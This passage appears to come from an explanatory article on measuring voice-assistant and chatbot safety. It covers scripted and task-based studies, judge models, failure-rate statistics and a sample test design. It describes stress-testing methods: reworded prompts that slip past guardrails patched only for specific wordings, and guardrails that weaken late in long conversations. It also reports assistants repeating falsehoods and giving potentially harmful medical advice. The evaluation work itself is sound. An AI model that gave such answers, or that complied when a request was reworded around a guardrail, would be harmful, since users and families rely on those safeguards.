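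In response to a statement about suicide, Siri and Google Now gave a helpline, while Cortana only searched the web. For the statement about rape, Cortana gave a hotline, but the other three assistants did not recognize the problem. None of the four recognized a statement about being abused.

A script makes such comparisons possible because every assistant is given the same words. In a pilot study, the researchers found that the speaker's sex, tone of voice and phone model didn't change the answers. Repeating a question sometimes did, so they asked each one until they heard nothing new. S Voice gave 12 different replies to a statement about depression, including a suggestion to seek professional help and a remark that the weather might be to blame.

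This procedure shows the range of answers but not how common each one is. The paper lists every reply regardless of frequency, so the remark about the weather might have come up every third time or hardly ever. Stopping when nothing new appears also misses rare answers. A tester who asks ten times has an 82 percent chance of missing a reply that occurs one time in 50.

Testing many phones also adds less evidence than it appears to. If the phone model makes no difference and the reply is scripted, 27 copies of Siri will give the same answer for the same reason, so the researchers have run one test 27 times.

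Another weakness of scripts is that they test particular words. In June 2018, Kocaballi, Quiroz and colleagues (2020), in *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts*, gave eight assistants nine prompts and a rewording of each, counting versions on different devices separately. The assistants responded appropriately to 55 percent of the original prompts and 38 percent of the reworded ones. Seven of the eight responded appropriately to the original statement about rape, but only four did to the reworded version.

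Results also varied by device. Siri on a phone gave appropriate answers to 7 of 12 questions about diet, drinking, exercise and smoking, while Siri on Apple's HomePod speaker gave none. The researchers had dropped questions that the assistants failed to recognize in a pilot, so mishearing is probably more common at home than in their results.

Both studies tested assistants that have since changed. A newer scripted test, *The Goldilocks Zone* (2025), put 30 suicide-related queries to five text-based AI tools and reported that 24 percent of the responses included a crisis hotline number. The rate varied widely between tools. Google's Gemini gave a number 29 times out of 30, Microsoft's Copilot 7 times, and the other three, all versions of ChatGPT or GPT-4, never did. The ranking also depended on what was counted, since Gemini came last for supportive content, which it included in only 6 answers,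 compared with 26 to 30 for the others.

A script can also cover a whole conversation, and then the timing of an answer matters. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) tested seven chatbots on a conversation in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Three gave a telephone number, but two of them waited until the second message after the disclosure. Those two would have received full credit if a tester had scored only the end of the conversation, but none if the tester had scored only the first reply after the disclosure.

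### Giving people a task

Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018), in *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, gave 54 adults written situations involving medicines or emergencies and had them consult Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in their own words, as people in trouble would. Participants had up to five minutes per task, then said what they would do but did not act on the advice. An internist and a pharmacist judged the worst harm that could follow from each potentially harmful action.

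The study is best known for finding that 29 percent of outcomes could have caused some harm and 16 percent could have caused death. These are shares of the 168 tasks in which the participant chose an action. In the other 226, the participant gave up or ran out of time. As shares of all 394 tasks, the figures are 12.4 and 6.9 percent.

The choice matters even more when comparing the three assistants. The paper's counts and percentages imply these totals:

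| Assistant | Tasks | Ended in an action | Potentially harmful actions | Share of all tasks | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 16% | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 21% | 27% |
| All three | 394 | 168 | 49 | 12% | 29% |

Siri had the worst result as a share of all tasks, and Google Assistant had the worst as a share of actions. Alexa looks very safe in the fifth column mainly because it seldom gave anyone an answer to act on, and its 11 actions are too few to conclude much from the sixth column.

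Both figures are shares of tasks, not questions, and participants typically made five attempts at each task. Yet *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) summarized the earlier study by saying that 29 percent of the "queries" could have led to harm. Someone who read only the later paper could easily conclude that nearly a third of medical questions to Siri or Alexa got a dangerous answer.

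The tasks were also harder than most everyday questions. Each required the assistant to consider several facts, such as an allergy and a current prescription. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote tasks beyond the assistants' abilities.

Realistic tasks can reveal failures that scripted questions would miss. One participant asked Siri how many drinks were safe with a prescribed opioid painkiller. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until 10. Someone scoring only Siri's reply would probably have rated it irrelevant rather than dangerous.

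For the same reason, the result isn't a failure rate for the assistant. Of the 44 harmful cases the researchers analyzed, they blamed the assistant alone for 13, the participant alone for 20, and both for 11. The method measures what happens when a particular person uses a particular assistant, which is what matters for safety but is harder to trace to a guardrail.

How an assistant presents an answer can change what people say they would do with it. In the 2021 experiment, 32 participants read medical questions to a simulated assistant that gave harmful advice. They were more likely to say they would follow the advice if the assistant had first repeated their question correctly, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. A spoken disclaimer made them much more likely to say they would talk to a health professional first.

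### A test of current assistants

Today's assistants understand far more questions than those of 2018, so testers now worry less about "I don't know" and more about fluent answers that are wrong. The NewsGuard audit described earlier was a scripted test with three wordings of each claim. ChatGPT failed 13 of 60 tries, Gemini failed 14, and Alexa+ failed none.

Blachez and colleagues sorted the replies into debunking, avoiding the question, and repeating the falsehood, which kept evasion separate from a correct answer.

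The wording of the prompt made more difference than the choice between ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT complied with 10 of 20 requests for a radio script based on a falsehood, and Gemini with 9. (The audit's opening paragraph swaps these two results.) The Decoder reports that each assistant failed on 5 percent of neutral questions, or 1 in 20. That leaves 2 failures for ChatGPT and 4 for Gemini on leading questions. If NewsGuard had asked only neutral questions, it would have reported a failure rate of 5 percent for each assistant instead of 22 or 23 percent.

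Sixty tries are also too few to show whether ChatGPT or Gemini fails more often. By a standard calculation, ChatGPT's 13 failures are compatible with a true failure rate of about 13 to 34 percent, and Gemini's 14 with about 14 to 35 percent. The gap between either assistant and Alexa+ is much too large to be due to chance.

### When a model keeps score

A tester can listen to 60 answers in an afternoon, but listening to 24,000 conversations isn't practical, so researchers often use a language model to score them. The scoring model can then fail as well as the assistant.

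In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) tested six audio-input models as judges of spoken conversations. They took 100 harmless artificial conversations of 3 to 10 turns and made 24,000 altered versions, each with one turn replaced by unsafe content at one of five levels of severity. The models rated the safety of each conversation from 0 to 1.

Because the judges gave scores instead of verdicts, the paper reports how far the average score fell when a conversation contained an unsafe turn, not how often the judges were wrong. It uses the severity level at which the fall was smallest, and a judge that detected none of the unsafe turns would get zero.

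When the judges had both the sound and an accurate transcript, MERaLiON-2-10B did best of the six, with a fall of 0.20 in its scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell by only 0.07, but its averages ranked the five severity levels correctly, so it detected the unsafe turns but hardly lowered its scores for them. Two models had negative results of about −0.11, which means that for at least one severity level they rated the unsafe conversations as safer, on average, than the originals.

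A judge that reads transcripts can do worse when they contain errors. Llama 3.1 8B, included for comparison, scored 0.46 with perfect transcripts but only 0.28 with automatic ones, although the better transcription program got only about 2 percent of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that the few words that make a turn unsafe may be among those lost.

Llama's result also depended heavily on whether the unsafe turn came first or last. This is a serious problem in studies of long conversations, because a judge that rates the same sentence differently in the first minute and the fortieth could make a toy's guardrails seem to weaken or improve when they haven't changed.

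Human raters make mistakes at this too. They listened to 160 of the conversations and recognized 97 percent of the unsafe ones, but also flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. The researchers suspect that a survey about safety makes people wary of innocent remarks.

As with safety filters, false alarms can far outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations are unsafe and that a judge makes mistakes at the same rates as these raters. The judge flags 97 of the unsafe conversations and 1,485 of the 9,900 safe ones, which gives a measured failure rate of 15.8 percent instead of the true 1 percent.

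If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.158 − 0.15) / (0.97 − 0.15), or about 1 percent. But a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the tester thought the rate was 14 percent instead of 15, the formula would give 2.2 percent, more than twice the true rate. It's safer to have the model sort the conversations and have people check everything it flags, along with a random sample of the rest to see what it missed.

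Two judges can also agree with each other less than it seems. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label answers to harmful requests as refusing, partly complying or complying. They agreed on 89.1 percent of the labels. But most answers were refusals, so judges who labeled at random in the same proportions would often have agreed as well. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

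κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Larsen reports a kappa of 0.62, which implies that chance would have produced about 71 percent agreement. The findings also depended on the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the same request received different labels on different tries for 32 percent of requests with one judge and 27 percent with the other.

### How many tries are enough?

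Suppose that an assistant gives a forbidden answer to some question with probability p each time, and that the tries don't affect one another. The chance of an acceptable answer is 1 − p on one try and (1 − p)ⁿ on all of n tries. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a voice assistant fails on 5 percent of tries, a tester who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance is only 18 percent.

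The same formula shows how much a clean result proves. If an assistant passes all n tries, the tester can look for the failure rate at which such a result would happen only 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would make the clean result even less likely, so statisticians call this the upper limit at 95 percent confidence.

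| Tries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Above about 30 tries, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer. Alexa+'s perfect score on NewsGuard's 60 prompts is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 4.9 percent on prompts of that kind. That limit may be too low, because the prompts covered only 20 claims, each worded three ways. If an assistant that recognizes a false claim in one wording usually recognizes it in all three, the audit is closer to 20 independent tries, and the limit rises to about 14 percent.

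Small failure rates matter because popular assistants answer so many questions. If an assistant fails on a question an average of once in a thousand times, a tester who asks it 20 times has a 98 percent chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one. But if customers ask the question a million times, the assistant will fail about 1,000 times. Bickmore and colleagues made the same point about medical advice in 2018, writing that even "exceedingly rare cases will likely occur in practice" at the scale on which people used these assistants.

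A tester with time for 300 tries also has to choose between asking 300 questions once each and asking 10 questions 30 times each. Asking many different questions is better for finding one that the assistant always fails, while repetition is better for finding one that it fails occasionally.

Larsen's results show why some repetition is necessary. He gave 876 harmful requests to four fairly small language models, 20 times each, varying the software's random choices and the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got answers whose labels differed between tries. At the lowest temperature, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5 to 12 percent still did. Larsen attributes this partly to tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic and partly to inconsistent scoring.

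For Llama 3.1 8B, a single try matched the request's most common label 92.5 percent of the time. Larsen recommends one to ten tries per request, depending on the model's temperature setting. That may be enough to compare models, but the most common label is the wrong standard for a product that families use. A model that refuses 19 times out of 20 is labeled as refusing, even though it fails 5 percent of the time. The owner of a smart speaker also can't normally look up its temperature setting.

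### Why 20 turns are not 20 tries

The formulas assume that one answer has no effect on the next, but within a conversation it usually does.

The rate of bad answers per turn does not show how those answers are spread across conversations. For example, two hypothetical toys could each give a bad answer on 1 percent of turns, in conversations of 20 turns. If the first toy's failures are independent, about 18 percent of its conversations contain at least one. If the second toy answers badly on every turn of one conversation in 100 and never in the others, only 1 percent of its conversations contain a bad answer, but the child in that conversation hears 20 of them.

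Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test that finds no failures. Fifteen conversations of 20 turns each give 300 turns. If the turns were independent and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 percent. If conversations passed or failed as a whole, as with the second toy, the tester would have only 15 independent tries, and the limit would be 18 percent.

Most products probably fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent tries is

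n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of turns, m is the number of turns in each conversation, and ρ measures how closely turns in the same conversation resemble one another, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 300 turns, 20 to a conversation, and a ρ of 0.3, the test is worth about 45 independent tries and the upper limit is roughly 6 percent. Ivry and Watanabe handled the same problem by treating the original conversation as their unit. They had 24,000 altered versions but calculated the uncertainty as if they had 100 items.

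The failure rate can also rise as a conversation continues. Suppose a toy fails on 0.1 percent of the first 40 exchanges and 5 percent of the next 20. A tester who stops after 40 exchanges has about a 4 percent chance of seeing a failure, and one who continues to 60 has about a 66 percent chance. (The figures are invented, but PIRG found the same general pattern in two toys.)

### A worked example

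Suppose a consumer group wants to know whether an assistant follows its maker's rule against giving reasons to vote for or against a candidate. Two people could run the following test in about a week.

| Part of the test | Amount | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | 4 questions, each asked about both candidates | Unequal treatment |
| Rewordings | 5 versions of each question | A guardrail that recognizes only certain words |
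| Devices | An old speaker, a speaker with a screen, and a phone | Differences between products with one name |
| Repeats | 10 fresh sessions for each wording on each device | Answers that appear only sometimes |
| Long conversations | 30, each with a test question after 20 minutes of harmless talk | Guardrails that weaken |
| Harmless questions | 20 permitted questions, asked 5 times on each device | Over-refusal |

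Multiplying the first four rows gives 1,200 tries, which take ten hours at 30 seconds each. The long conversations take another ten hours and the harmless questions take two and a half, leaving the rest of the week for scoring.

The group shouldn't write all the wordings itself. It could borrow from the realistic-task method by describing the situation to 20 people and writing down how they ask. The harmless questions, such as what office a candidate is running for or when the polls close, should resemble the risky ones.

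A fresh session means a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off or erased. The testers should mix questions about the two candidates in random order. If they asked about one on Monday and the other on Thursday, a software change on Tuesday could look like political bias.

Testers should agree on how to score answers before they ask the first question. Useful categories are a forbidden answer, a refusal, a permitted answer, and a misheard question. Two people should then score every transcript separately, with the candidates' names blanked out so that the scorers' own politics can't affect the result, and the testers should report how often the two agreed. For each try, they should also keep the audio and record the date and time, software version, account type, country, and any child profile or personality style.

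Suppose the assistant gives forbidden answers in 12 of 600 tries for one candidate and 3 of 600 for the other. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 28, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The testers should also check which wordings and devices produced the 12. If 11 of them were replies to one wording on the old speaker, the testers have found a fault in how that speaker handles that wording, not a general preference for a candidate.

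If none of the 1,200 tries fails, the upper limit on the average failure rate for these questions is about 0.25 percent. But each wording was tried only ten times on each device, so the limit for any single wording on a single device is 26 percent.

Thirty long conversations are only enough to detect a large change. If 9 of the 30 end in a forbidden answer, compared with 1 of 30 when the group asks the same questions in the first minute, chance would produce a difference that large only about one time in 80. A rise from 1 to 3 could easily be due to chance.

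### What silent updates do to replication

Another group that repeats this test six months later may be testing a different product. A maker can change the language model, its written instructions, a filter or the list of manual overrides on its own servers without changing the software version shown on the speaker. Companies also tend to release updates gradually, so two identical speakers can behave differently on the same day. The date of each attempt is therefore often the best available clue to which version the testers used.

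The two scripted health studies show how quickly results can become outdated. In the winter of 2015–16, Cortana was the only one of four assistants to give a hotline in response to the statement about rape. In June 2018, it was the only one of eight that didn't respond appropriately to the same words. Cortana may have had no local number to give, since the second test apparently took place in Australia, but the other assistants had clearly changed.

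If a second tester can't reproduce a failure, counts of failures and tries help show why. If an assistant failed on 6 of 30 tries in March and 0 of 30 in June, something has probably changed, because luck alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in 42. If the March report was a single clip with no count, 30 clean tries in June show only that the current failure rate is probably below 9.5 percent.

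The second tester can then reword the question to find out what kind of fix the maker made. If the published wording now gets a safe answer but new wordings don't, the maker has probably patched that question and left the underlying fault. The results of Kocaballi and colleagues fit this pattern, with the assistants doing better on the published wordings than on the new ones. But the published wordings may just have been more ordinary ways of saying the same thing, which could explain the difference without any patch.

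Testers can prepare for updates by leaving some questions unpublished and using them in the next round, so that the maker can't fix the answers individually. They can also ask a few fixed questions at the beginning and end of each test. If those answers change noticeably during the week, the testers should analyze the tries from before and after the change separately.
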